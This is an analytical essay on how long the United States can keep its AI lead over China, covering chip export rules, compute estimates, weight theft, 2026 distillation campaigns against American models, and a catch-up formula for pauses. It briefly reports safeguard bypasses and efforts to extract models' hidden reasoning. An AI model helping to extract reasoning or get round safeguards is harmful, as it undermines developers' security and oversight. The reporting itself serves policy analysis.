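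In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licenses to export advanced chips almost anywhere. ("Diffusion" here means the spread of chips, not of knowledge.) The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule. That November, Trump decided against letting Nvidia sell China a version of Blackwell, its newest generation of chips at the time, but in December he allowed sales of the H200, the best chip of the previous generation. IFP calculates that the H200 is almost six times as powerful as the H20, the best chip Nvidia had been able to sell to China until then.

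The H200 policy took effect in January 2026. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review. The seller must show that exports will not delay American orders, and a US laboratory must test the chips. Shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of what its maker has shipped to American customers. The buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.

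Later changes tightened access through other countries. In May, BIS (2026) reminded exporters that Chinese companies' foreign branches still needed licenses. Then, on November 19, a new rule came into force to close the gap for rented computing. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026), a law firm's guide, sets out the main provisions:

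- A seller needs a license if it knows that its chips will go to a data center that provides significant computing power to Chinese companies. The threshold equals about 570 chips of the most powerful kind that the January policy covers.
- Sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need a license, except for sales to qualifying American companies there.
- Data centers that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license.
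- BIS formally withdrew most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its controls on model weights.

The guide mentions no change to the H200 policy, so as of December 2026 Nvidia may apply to sell H200s, but not its best chips, to China. Chinese companies can no longer count on renting Nvidia's best chips abroad. The November rule is too recent to have affected any measured lag.

These rules can change much faster than the supply of chips. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department imposed the November rule without first asking for public comment. Enforcement also depends on diplomacy. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Associated Press, 2026) describes a dispute over Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of sending Nvidia chips to China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent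 said the Commerce Department had been late to restrict sales to Megaspeed. Trump suggested Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have waited to avoid a "blow up" with China.

### How large the compute gap is

Estimates of the American advantage in compute range from nearly nothing to about 49:1, mostly because they measure different things under different policies.

| What the estimate compares | Assumed conditions | Result | Source |
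|---|---|---|---|
| US and Chinese compute produced in 2026 | No exports and no smuggling | 21–49 to 1 | IFP |
| US and Chinese compute produced in 2026 | Unlimited H200 exports | 1.2–6.7 to 1 | IFP |
| Compute each country can use | Tighter US restrictions | About 11 to 1 | Study cited by Anthropic |
| Huawei's output in 2026 as a share of Nvidia's | Includes stockpiled and smuggled memory | Under 4% | Epoch AI |
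| Huawei's output in 2028 as a share of Nvidia's | Chinese-made memory only | About 1% | Epoch AI |

IFP's range of 21 to 49 depends on how developers use Blackwell chips. These chips are about three times as fast when they calculate with shorter, less precise numbers, but few developers were known to be using them this way when IFP wrote. In the export scenarios, the result also depends on how many H200s China would buy. IFP assumed Chinese government subsidies of up to $15 billion and some continued smuggling of Blackwells. It also allowed for the possibility that making H200s for China would use memory and factory capacity that could have made better chips for Americans. Exports would then slow the leader as well as help the follower.

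Anthropic does not name the study behind the 11-to-1 figure or give its assumptions. The figure is lower than IFP's, perhaps because it describes the compute each country can use, which may include older and rented chips, while IFP counts one year's production.

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million chips in 2026, with the combined computing power of 880,000 H100s, and that Nvidia will make 5.9 million, with the power of 23 million H100s. Huawei's chips would have about 4 percent of the computing power of Nvidia's, and 6 percent even at the extremes of Epoch's confidence intervals. The comparison leaves out other Chinese chipmakers, but also the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. An analysis that Anthropic cites also gives 4 percent for 2026, falling to 2 percent in 2027.

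In November 2026, Epoch AI also compared single sites and found that Huawei's data center at Horinger has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the American data center Colossus 2. This indicates how large a training run China could concentrate in one place with its own chips, which matters more for the next frontier model than the national total does.

China's total stock of compute is harder to estimate. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* added up the supply of chips and got the equivalent of about 2.8 million H100s. Corvino's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* separately estimated what Chinese developers need to train and run their models, and got nearly the same number. The agreement is limited support for that number, because Corvino's estimate depends on how much of the time the chips are in use. Corvino's method gives a minimum of 558,000, which rises to 2.8 million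 if Chinese chips are busy 20 percent of the time, but only to 1.4 million if they are busy 40 percent of the time. ChinaTalk claims only that its estimate is right within a factor of ten.

The H200 decision shows how much one policy can change these numbers. IFP (2026) calculates that the January rule could allow exports of up to a million chips, with about four times the computing power of the chips China could make itself that year. *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, puts the limit at 890,000 chips, enough to raise China's total processing power by more than 250 percent over its projected level for 2026.

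Both figures look too high compared with Epoch AI's. An H200 has about the processing power of an H100, so a million of them would add a little more than the 880,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI expects from Huawei alone. The estimates probably differ because the studies define Chinese production differently. Most of Huawei's 2026 chips use either foreign memory or a slower substitute for HBM. By any of these estimates, full use of the rule would give China at least twice as much new compute as Huawei alone would. Actual deliveries may be much smaller than the rule permits.

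### Could controls lock in a lead of one to two years?

In a May 2026 paper, Anthropic argued that the United States could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months over China by acting against smuggling, foreign data centers and distillation. The paper describes two scenarios for 2028. In the first, the United States has closed these channels, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and pulling further away. In the second, the channels have stayed open or the United States has loosened its controls, and Chinese models are only a few months behind.

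Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument, which is a reason to look for support elsewhere. It competes with Chinese developers that offer cheaper models, it wants to stop them from copying its own, and it needs the chips that Chinese companies would otherwise buy. Chris McGuire, a China specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), also thinks controls work. In *How 2026 Could Decide the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, which he wrote with Duffy and colleagues, he credits the controls with helping American companies build a seven-month lead.

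One objection is that Chinese models are only months behind, even though Nvidia already makes 25 times as much compute as Huawei.

Suppose that ability depends only on training compute, and that both countries' compute grows fourfold a year. A follower with a twenty-fifth of the leader's compute would then be about 28 months behind, one with an eleventh would be about 21 months behind, and one with 40 percent would be only eight months behind. The last figure is close to the average lag since 2023, which is seven months, and 40 percent is roughly where Sullivan put China's effective share once he included smuggling and remote access. The observed lag is therefore consistent with China using far more compute than it makes.

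The same calculation gives some support to Anthropic's range. An advantage of 11 to 1 is worth 12 months if compute grows elevenfold a year, and 24 months if it grows a little over threefold. But the calculation leaves out what a follower learns from the leader, which was enough to hold the lag at eight months in the earlier example. A lead of a year or more would therefore require the United States to slow copying as well as restrict chips, and Anthropic's proposal includes both.

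Recent Chinese models are further evidence that Chinese developers rely on access to American technology that the United States could restrict. CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026) reports a White House statement that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on banned American chips in Thailand and on data illicitly obtained from American developers. A joint American and British assessment put K3 about six months behind American models in cyber ability. McGuire concludes that China has stayed six to eight months behind only by relying more on American technology. If the White House is right about K3, the November rule should make the next such model harder to train.

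The historical record is less favorable to the controls. Some experts measured the lead in years when the controls began, but by January 2025 it was down to months. Supporters can reply that Chinese companies were buying a million Nvidia chips a year at the time, so the period is weak evidence about strict controls, and that the lead might have disappeared without any controls. Both replies are reasonable, but they also mean that McGuire's seven-month lag is not evidence that the controls worked, because nobody knows what the lag would have been without them.

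A lead of about 12 months seems plausible if the United States enforces the November rule and also makes copying much harder. A two-year lead would require almost complete success at both, against companies that have so far found a way around each restriction. Moonshot's forecast also supports the lower figure. The company expects to wait longer between releases without foreign computing power, which would add about six months to its maximum lag.

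### Will controls help China build its own chip industry?

Opponents argue that the controls may eventually shorten the lead, even if they lengthen it now. A Chinese developer has little reason to struggle with Huawei's chips if it can buy Nvidia's. If it can't, it has to make Huawei's work, and its money and expertise help Huawei become a competitor to Nvidia.

Epoch AI describes how this could work through software. Nvidia's software is good partly because the best AI developers push its chips to their limits, which exposes faults that Nvidia fixes. Chinese developers could do the same for Huawei if controls move more of their work onto its chips. They may also be more willing than American companies to share details of their models, which would help Huawei design better chips. Those chips would help the developers build better models, and so on.

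There are signs that the change has begun. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* observes that the rollout of Chinese chips seems to have accelerated as the controls tightened. Developers already use the chips to run popular models for customers and are starting to train models on them. Chinese factories may already be able to make far more of them. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimates that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, could make tens of millions of Ascend processor dies a year if it devoted all its advanced capacity to them.

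China may also respond by competing in areas where it needs fewer advanced chips. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* argues that the controls have encouraged China to spread cheap, near-frontier models through its industry and abroad. China is strong in robots, batteries and wireless networks, and could become the main supplier of AI for factories and devices. It could also retaliate against tighter controls by withholding raw materials and magnets that American industry needs. Measuring the lead only by each country's best model would leave out China's strength in these markets and its control over these supplies.

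The case against the controls is weaker when it claims that Chinese chips could soon replace American ones. SemiAnalysis counted processor dies, but a finished AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which Epoch AI finds is the main constraint on Huawei's production. Only about 240,000 of Huawei's expected 1.5 million chips in 2026 use Chinese-made HBM. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM in 2028 as its entire domestic supply, it would produce only about 11 percent as much compute as Nvidia.

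The software for Huawei's chips is also years behind. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Running a finished model is easier than training one, so widespread use of Chinese chips to serve customers does not show that they can train the next frontier model. But it does free American chips for training, which would help a Chinese developer even if Huawei's chips never became good enough for training.

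Chinese executives mostly describe the controls as a serious obstacle. Rhodium Group reports that leading Chinese developers have repeatedly said that limited compute is a core constraint on competing at the frontier. Anthropic quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who called the effect of supplying restricted American chips to China "huge, really huge", and who dismissed the idea that importing them would slow China's progress towards self-sufficiency. Executives who want to buy chips have reason to exaggerate their need for them, but they also have reason to reassure investors that they can manage without them, so their complaints deserve some weight.

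Selling chips to China would probably not persuade it to stop building its own, either. Beijing launched its main chip programs years before the 2022 controls. In 2025 Chinese regulators banned imports of two weakened Nvidia chips, including the H20, apparently to promote domestic alternatives. IFP concludes that Beijing would keep buying Huawei's chips whatever the United States sold, so American chips would add to China's compute without replacing Chinese production. Michael Horowitz, writing in the collection by McGuire and colleagues, also thinks H200 sales will do more to help China compete than to weaken its incentive to invest, though he calls this an open question.

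In the long run, a ban on chips gives Huawei customers, while a ban on chipmaking machines makes it harder for Huawei to supply them. Because SMIC cannot buy the most advanced machines, Epoch AI expects it to remain at roughly its current level of precision until at least the end of the decade. The argument that controls help Huawei therefore counts mainly against banning chips. A ban on machines gives China a reason to develop its own machines, but Epoch AI does not expect those before 2030.

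### Before and after 2030

Epoch AI tested an optimistic case for China in 2030, in which the country's capacity to make high-bandwidth memory (HBM) grows 18-fold from the end of 2026. Huawei would then produce the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s a year, up from 880,000 in 2026. That is only 12 to 18 percent of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2028. Huawei also plans to stack layers of processor circuits to make up for less precise manufacturing, but its first Ascend chip of this kind is due in 2030, two years after Nvidia's equivalent.

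The controls should therefore lengthen the lead for the rest of this decade, and any harm to the lead from a stronger Chinese chip industry should come mostly after that. Whether this is a good trade depends on when the lead matters most. Anthropic expects transformative AI systems by 2028, which would make a longer lead this decade worth having even if it means a stronger Huawei in the 2030s. Rhodium Group advises governments to plan backwards from the 2030s. If AI advances more slowly than Anthropic expects, much of the benefit of the controls could be gone before the United States most needs a lead.

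AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* proposes a compromise in which the United States would aim for a fixed advantage instead of the largest possible one. It would sell China limited numbers of chips about as good as China's own. Chinese developers would then have less reason to move to Huawei, and the United States would keep most of its advantage. The January policy is more generous, permitting chips with about 32 percent more processing power than the best Huawei chip available when IFP compared them. Even the compromise would shorten the American lead in the near term, because Huawei cannot meet Chinese demand and every chip sold would add to Chinese developers' supply.

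## How much do security and secrecy lengthen a lead?

In the first section's example, three quarters of the follower's progress comes from the leader. Chip controls do little about that part, so to reduce it the leader has to guard what it knows.

### How knowledge gets out

The table sets out six routes by which a leader's knowledge can reach a follower.

| Route | What the follower gets | How much of the gap it can close | What the leader can choose |
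|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | Ideas, and proof that a method works | Part, once the follower has rebuilt the work | What to publish |
| Staff moves | Practical know-how | Part, over months | Pay, contracts, how many people know the whole method |
| Open-weight release | A complete working model | The whole gap up to that model, at once | Whether to publish weights, and how old a model's weights to publish |
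| Distillation | Selected abilities of a model on sale | Much of the gap in those abilities, up to roughly the level of the model on sale | Whom to serve, how much reasoning to show, whether to release the model |
| Theft of code | Methods for building this model and the next | Part, after a new training run | Who inside the company can see what |
| Theft of weights | The leader's best model, perhaps before its release | The whole gap, at once | How well to protect the computers that hold the weights |

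A leader can't keep its methods fully secret while selling its models, because a released model shows rivals that the method behind it works, as o1 did. An engineer who changes employers takes more detailed knowledge, including which expensive experiments failed. That knowledge is most useful to a follower short of chips, which lacks the compute to repeat those experiments.

American open-weight models currently give China little, because the best of them is behind China's own. Within China, open weights spread what one developer has copied. According to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, once one Chinese developer has absorbed an American model's abilities, the others can freely distill from that developer's models. Anthropic observed in May 2026 that Chinese companies seemed to be starting to keep their best models private, which would slow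 this second round of copying. But Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November.

### Stolen weights

A follower that steals a model's weights gets the finished model without training it. In the example, the 12-point gap falls to zero as soon as the follower gets the stolen model running. But the leader still has its chips and researchers and keeps gaining 2 points a month, while the follower has nothing left to copy and at first gains only half a point a month. The gap is back to 6 points after five and a half months and 9 points after 11.

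A thief who steals a model's weights is still behind in other ways. The weights don't reveal the training data or the experiments that failed, so the thief still has to work out how to build the next model. The thief also needs chips to run the stolen one. With a tenth of the leader's chips, it can run only about a tenth as many copies, whether to serve customers or to do research.

This recovery depends on the leader continuing to improve its AI. If the leader has paused to work on safety, the theft eliminates the whole catch-up time, eleven months in the example, and the follower takes the lead with its next improvement. A leader that plans to pause therefore needs secure weights even more than one that plans to race. A spy who stayed inside the leader's network could also keep the gap near zero by stealing each new model. A stolen model that is good at AI research may also help the follower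 build its successor. If it doubled the follower's own research, the gap would level off at 8 points instead of 12.

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) lists 38 distinct ways to steal weights and defines five levels of security, from one that would keep out amateurs to one that would withstand the top-priority operations of the most capable states. It concludes that protection against the most capable attackers would take much more investment over the coming years.

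Developers have strengthened their defenses since then. CNAS reports heavy spending on cybersecurity and on programs to detect disloyal staff. In May 2025, Anthropic adopted a stricter security standard for its strongest models, but did not design it to stop state programs that specifically target the company. Outsiders can't easily tell where any developer now stands on RAND's scale, because companies describe their defenses only in general terms. AI has also become much better at finding software flaws, which can help attackers as well as defenders.

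One indirect sign suggests that Chinese developers do not have the weights of the best American models. According to American companies, they ran thousands of fake accounts in 2026 to copy commercially available models, which would have been a poor use of effort if they already had the weights. The sign is weak, since a state that had stolen weights would hide the theft and might not share them with its companies. A planner should assume that a determined state could steal a frontier model and that the public might not find out for some time.

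### The distillation disputes of 2026

A follower can train its model on a stronger American model's answers. It can also use the stronger model to clean up training data or grade its own model's attempts at hard problems, as CNAS describes. All this work runs on the American company's chips, so the follower doesn't have to use its own. The most valuable material is the reasoning a model writes out before its answer, which American companies often hide or summarize.

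In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The same month, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* attributed further campaigns to seven Chinese developers and gave counts for five of them.

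| Developer | Anthropic's February count | Anthropic's September count |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | None | 151 million exchanges, May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million in 14 days |
| Z.AI | None | 3.4 million in 17 days |
| Xiaomi | None | 400,000 in 20 days |
| MiniMax | 13 million | Not given |

The increase between the two reports may partly reflect better detection. The periods also differ, so the counts do not rank the companies.

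On September 8, three American security agencies issued an advisory that named six Chinese companies. The agencies traced DeepSeek's activity back to at least late 2024, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. Three weeks later, OpenAI disclosed in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* that it had stopped a campaign that began in the first week of July and tried to extract its models' hidden reasoning. OpenAI linked part of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot but offered no hard evidence, as Johnson (2026) noted in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*.

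China's Commerce Ministry called the American allegations groundless. It defended distillation as a common practice that American companies use too, and threatened countermeasures if Washington used the allegations as a pretext to act against Chinese companies (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). Alibaba did not answer a request for comment from the state-run Global Times. The newspaper's article, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), quoted Tian Feng, the former head of a research institute at SenseTime, who accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder". SenseTime was one of the seven developers in Anthropic's September report.

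In July the White House accused Moonshot of distilling American models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, to build Kimi K3. Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied that Fable had gone public on July 1 and K3 on July 15, and joked that the company must have trained a frontier model in 15 days. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) also quotes outside experts who saw no evidence for the charge and pointed out that nobody holds copyright in a model's output. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, would not confirm that Moonshot had distilled K3, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*.

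Xian's reply is good evidence that K3 is not mainly a copy of Fable. It is weaker than it sounds, though, because Anthropic first released Fable before July 1, which was when customers regained access after a temporary government ban. The reply also doesn't rule out that Moonshot learned from older models, which Anthropic says were the main targets of the campaigns it caught. The campaign OpenAI detected began too late to explain much of K3 but early enough to help its successor.

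Outsiders can't check the counts because the American companies hold the records of these campaigns, and those companies compete with the ones they accuse. Still, large-scale copying very probably took place, since several companies and the security agencies describe the same practice and the Commerce Ministry defended it. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* notes that the disclosures do not measure how much the copying improved Chinese models.

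### How much distillation helps

Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy, has given the most direct estimate. In July 2026, he put the American lead at six to nine months and said it could have been "a year to 18 months" without distillation (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). In the first section's example, the lag doubles if the follower absorbs the leader's knowledge half as fast. Chhabra's figures therefore imply that distillation accounts for about half of what China learns from the United States, and that papers, staff moves, theft and other channels account for the rest.

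CNAS explains why nobody has tested such a claim directly. A researcher would have to train a Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data, but has no access to the model, its training data or the distilled data. The training runs alone would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Comparing test scores does not settle the question either. Chinese models do better on coding and science than on abstract puzzles, which could mean that their developers copied the abilities that were easiest to copy, or that they concentrated on the useful ones.

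The volume of copied material is large. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI estimated that the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's February report contained 150 to 400 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models process. DeepSeek used only about 6.4 billion tokens of worked examples to train R1, according to an Epoch AI estimate that CNAS cites. At the same number of tokens per exchange as in Lambert's estimate, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would contain 1.4 to 3.8 trillion tokens. But developers filter such data heavily, and a second trillion tokens may add much less than the first. Epoch AI's limited tests on publicly available distilled models found meaningful improvements on particular benchmarks but did not measure the gain in months.

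The Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* recounts that a team led by the Chinese Academy of Sciences got Alibaba's Qwen-Max to identify itself as Claude and DeepSeek-V3 to name OpenAI as its maker. These answers do not prove a deliberate distillation campaign, because models can also pick up such statements from web pages full of other models' output.

A developer can also build a strong model without distillation. Microsoft AI (2026) trained MAI-Thinking-1 without distilling any other developer's model, and the company ranks it among the strongest models of its size at coding and scientific reasoning. Microsoft has far more compute than any Chinese developer, so its success suggests that distillation substitutes for resources and that losing it would badly hurt a follower short of chips.

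Chinese developers would try to replace distillation. A former ByteDance researcher cited by Anthropic called it a shortcut that spares companies the cost of building their own data pipelines. Without it, they would have to build those pipelines and would do more of their own research. CNAS finds that China's industry for supplying expert training data is underdeveloped, so this would take time. Chhabra's extra six to nine months is therefore best read as an upper estimate for a complete stop to distillation. A gain of a few months seems more likely, and it would build up gradually as older copied abilities lost their value.

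### How far a leader can stop it

American companies can make copying much harder. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that OpenAI's testers extracted hidden reasoning in 54 percent of attempts on GPT-6 Astra but in only 0.2 percent on GPT-6.2 Astra. In another OpenAI experiment, models trained on exact reasoning did better than models trained on summaries of it, so hiding the reasoning reduces what a copier gains, although a copier can still learn from the visible answers.

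Copiers can also move to an easier target. Z.AI first tried to copy Fable's hacking skills, but Anthropic's safeguards spoiled the results. Z.AI then switched to an older Claude model and another American company's best model because its staff judged their safeguards weaker, according to Anthropic. The country's lead therefore depends heavily on its least protected frontier developer. No single company can fix this, and CNAS says privacy rules and legal limits keep companies from pooling what they see.

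Uren (2026) doubts that even joint action would work. In *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, he describes a gray market where resellers offer Chinese students, programmers and hobbyists access to American models at 70 to 90 percent below the official price. Some resellers record their customers' exchanges with the models and sell the records to AI developers. Ordinary demand therefore produces data for copying the models, and new accounts replace the ones that companies close. Chhabra said Anthropic was closing on the order of millions of accounts a week.

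Sanctions could discourage copying. Just Security recommends starting with trade restrictions on the companies responsible and moving to full financial sanctions if the copying continues, though it warns that China could retaliate by withholding critical minerals. The US government has so far been reluctant to impose such penalties. Uren cites a Reuters report that the administration had planned to put more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, on a trade blacklist in June 2026 but held back to avoid a confrontation.

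Uren seems right to be pessimistic about stopping distillation altogether, but too pessimistic about slowing it. Better blocking was reportedly one reason Z.AI's next flagship missed its November date. A developer that can buy fewer copied exchanges, and only without the reasoning, will learn more slowly, which is enough to lengthen a lead.

### Withholding a model

A company can most reliably prevent distillation by not selling the model. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, only to selected partners so that they could repair their software. With its help, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Anthropic reported in September that it had found no attempts to distill Mythos Preview or its successor, Mythos 5. All the distillation campaigns it described targeted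 models on general sale. This is what we would expect if restricting access works, though Anthropic may have missed some attempts.

Withholding models also makes the leader's true lead larger than its public one. Suppose the leader in the example keeps each new model private for three months, and the follower can learn only from released models. The follower settles six months behind the leader's best public model, as before, but nine months behind its best private one. Each month of withholding eventually adds a month to the true lead without changing the public one. Staff moves and theft reduce this gain because they can also give the follower information about unreleased models.

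A company has strong reasons to sell eventually, and Anthropic soon offered much of the same ability more widely through Fable, with safeguards to block misuse. Fortune's *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026) reports that the US government temporarily imposed export controls on both Fable and Mythos after Amazon researchers found a way around the safeguards. The government lifted the controls at the end of June. Uren thinks they probably would have prevented distillation, but only by keeping nearly everyone from using the models.

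Withholding also didn't keep Chinese developers away from this level of ability for long. K3 arrived only three months after Mythos Preview. The joint American and British assessment put it about six months behind American models in hacking, although Fortune called it a Mythos-level model that had arrived months ahead of schedule. But by the end of September, less than six months after Mythos Preview appeared, Anthropic was warning that Z.AI's GLM-5.3 rivaled Mythos in hacking, according to Ruberry (2026) in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*. Withholding may still have delayed GLM-5.3, because Z.AI had to copy from weaker models.

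### What secrecy costs

A company that withholds its best model gives up sales that would help pay for its next chips. Secrecy inside the company also slows research, because people who can't see each other's work repeat the same mistakes. If American developers stop publishing, they also lose access to each other's ideas. In the example, if secrecy slows the leader's research by a tenth, it has to slow the follower's copying by about 13 percent just to keep the gap at 12 points. Protecting the weights probably meets this requirement easily, since few researchers need to copy them off the company's computers. Strict limits on who may discuss methods are less likely to meet it.

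Secrecy also hinders outside safety work. O'Shei objects that customers pay for a model's reasoning and need to see it, because it often gives the first sign that an AI agent has gone wrong. Without it, a faulty process can run longer before anyone notices. Researchers at Amazon, not Anthropic, found the flaw in Fable's safeguards, which shows the value of outside access. A model that only a few partners can use gets fewer such checks, although those partners may examine it more closely than the public would.

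Secrecy can also alarm a rival, which may assume the worst about a lead it can't see, as the United States did during the missile gap, and secret progress makes a later promise to slow down harder to believe. A leader can reduce this danger by hiding its methods but not its abilities, for instance by letting a tester that both sides trust publish an unreleased model's scores. Anthropic did something similar when it announced what Mythos Preview could do while keeping the model from the public. But openness about a large lead can alarm a rival too. In response to the announcement, one Chinese security analyst said that China was "still sharpening our swords" while the other side had mounted a Gatling gun.

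## How long can a leader slow down before it is overtaken?

A leader can stop completely for as long as its catch-up time. The running example in the earlier sections is a simple version of the model Gan built to calculate that time.

### The catch-up formula

In the simple version, the follower's own research adds a fixed amount, a, to its progress each month, and diffusion adds a fixed share, δ (delta), of the gap, G. In the example, a is half a point and δ is one eighth.

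If the leader halts, the gap shrinks by a + δG each month. It reaches zero after

ln(1 + δG/a) / δ months,

where ln is the natural logarithm. The ratio δG/a compares diffusion with own research at the moment the leader halts. In the example, where the follower starts 12 points behind, the ratio is 3, so it needs ln(4) divided by one eighth, or 11.1 months.

Catching up takes nearly twice the six-month lag because diffusion fades as the gap closes. The follower closes the first 6 points in under four months but needs more than seven for the remaining 6, because by then it depends mostly on its own slow research.

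The catch-up time divided by the lag is (1 + r) ln(1 + r) / r, where r = δG/a is the ratio of the follower's progress from diffusion to the progress from its own research. This depends only on r, so we can calculate r from the two times. Gan uses a lag of six months and a catch-up time of 12 months. The catch-up time is twice the lag, so r is about 3.9, which means that diffusion supplies about 80 percent of the follower's progress.

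The 80 percent figure is an estimate based on two judgements from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, that the American lead is roughly four to eight months and that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. With a 12-month catch-up time, a four-month lag implies that diffusion supplies 94 percent of the follower's progress, and an eight-month lag implies 58 percent. The calculation is also somewhat circular, because the AI Futures Project gave China a year in the belief that China copies a great deal, and the formula turns that belief back into a percentage.

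Better data would not soon settle how long a leader can slow down before it is overtaken. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 calls the catch-up time a forward-looking gap and considers it more uncertain than the lag, because forecasting it requires assumptions about compute, talent and how much AI will speed up research.

Gan's full model, which builds on *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), adds acceleration. It measures capability on a scale from 0, where AI can do all the software engineering in AI research, to 1, where AI outperforms top human experts at almost every mental task. A leader at full speed covers the scale in 18 months, another figure from the AI Futures Project. The first half takes about 15 months and the second half only three, because better models speed up research and compute doubles every six months. Four times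 as much compute only doubles the speed of research. In this version, diffusion supplies 81 percent of the follower's initial progress and closes 10.6 percent of the gap each month.

### Slowing down instead of stopping

A leader can also keep moving at a reduced speed, v. The gap then changes by v − a − δG each month. If the gap is wide, the follower has a lot to copy and gains on the leader. If the gap is narrow, the follower has little to copy and falls back. The two effects balance when the gap equals

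(v − a) / δ,

which is the resting gap. The table gives the resting gap in the example for several speeds, with the lag and catch-up time once the gap has settled.

| Leader's speed, points a month | Resting gap | Calendar lag | Catch-up time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 28 points | 7 months | 17 months |
| 2 | 12 points | 6 months | 11 months |
| 1.5 | 8 points | 5.3 months | 9 months |
| 1 | 4 points | 4 months | 5.5 months |
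| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A leader that halves its speed from 2 points a month to 1 can stay ahead indefinitely. But its gap shrinks by two thirds and its catch-up time by half, while its lag falls by only two months. A leader that watched only the lag could easily underestimate how much of its lead it had lost.

At half a point a month, the leader advances at the same pace as the follower would through its own research alone. The gap shrinks towards zero, but the follower never catches up. If the leader goes any slower, the follower overtakes it. At a quarter of a point a month, the leader would lose its lead in less than 16 months, compared with 11 if it stopped.

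The strongest evidence for a fixed lead was that Chinese models have stayed about seven months behind since 2023. The resting gap weakens this evidence, because a lead can hold steady while the leader's progress and the follower's catching up are in balance, then shrink if the leader slows down. That balance depends on how fast the leader chooses to go, how much its security slows copying, how much the follower's government spends on research, and which chips other governments let the follower buy. The lag may have stayed steady only because nobody has changed these choices much.

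A steady lag doesn't prove that strategy matters either, because a lead that nobody could influence would look the same. The two cases would look different only after a large change in policy. The gap then moves halfway to its new steady level in about 0.7/δ months, which is five and a half months in the example and six and a half in Gan's calibration. If American companies halved diffusion, the adjustment would take twice as long. Any effect of the late-2026 crackdown on distillation would then be only about half complete by the end of 2027, so an unchanged lag next spring would be weak evidence that the crackdown had failed.

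### Chips or secrecy?

A leader that wants a longer pause can reduce the follower's own research, mainly by restricting chips, or reduce diffusion, mainly through security. Gan compares three such changes in the full model, where the catch-up time starts at 12 months:

- Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity adds 1.3 months.
- Cutting the speed of the follower's own research by 25 percent adds 1.5 months.
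- Halving diffusion adds 2.9 months.

The comparison that seems to favor secrecy uses cuts of different sizes. When the catch-up time is twice the lag, cutting either the follower's own research or diffusion by 10 percent adds about 0.6 months. By the simple formula, halving either one would lengthen a 12-month catch-up time to a little over 16 months.

Small, equal percentage cuts in a follower's own research and in diffusion have the same effect only if the catch-up time is twice the lag. The cut in own research adds that percentage of the lag, while the cut in diffusion adds that percentage of the difference between the catch-up time and the lag. For example, with a lag of six months and a catch-up time of eight, a 10 percent cut in own research would add about 0.6 months, and the same cut in diffusion would add about 0.2. Restricting chips therefore works better than secrecy against a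 follower that relies mostly on its own research, but worse against one that mostly copies.

The comparison above starts every case from the same gap, so it suits a leader that acts only when it is about to pause. If the leader acts years earlier, the gap also widens before the pause begins. In the running example, halving the follower's own research eventually raises the catch-up time from 11 months to nearly 17. Halving diffusion raises it to 22 months and doubles the lag from six months to 12, the bottom of the range that Anthropic says the United States could lock in. Early preparation therefore favors secrecy over slowing the follower's research, although Gan does not model the cost or feasibility of either policy. Cutting a rival's research by 25 percent may be much easier than halving everything it learns from the leader.

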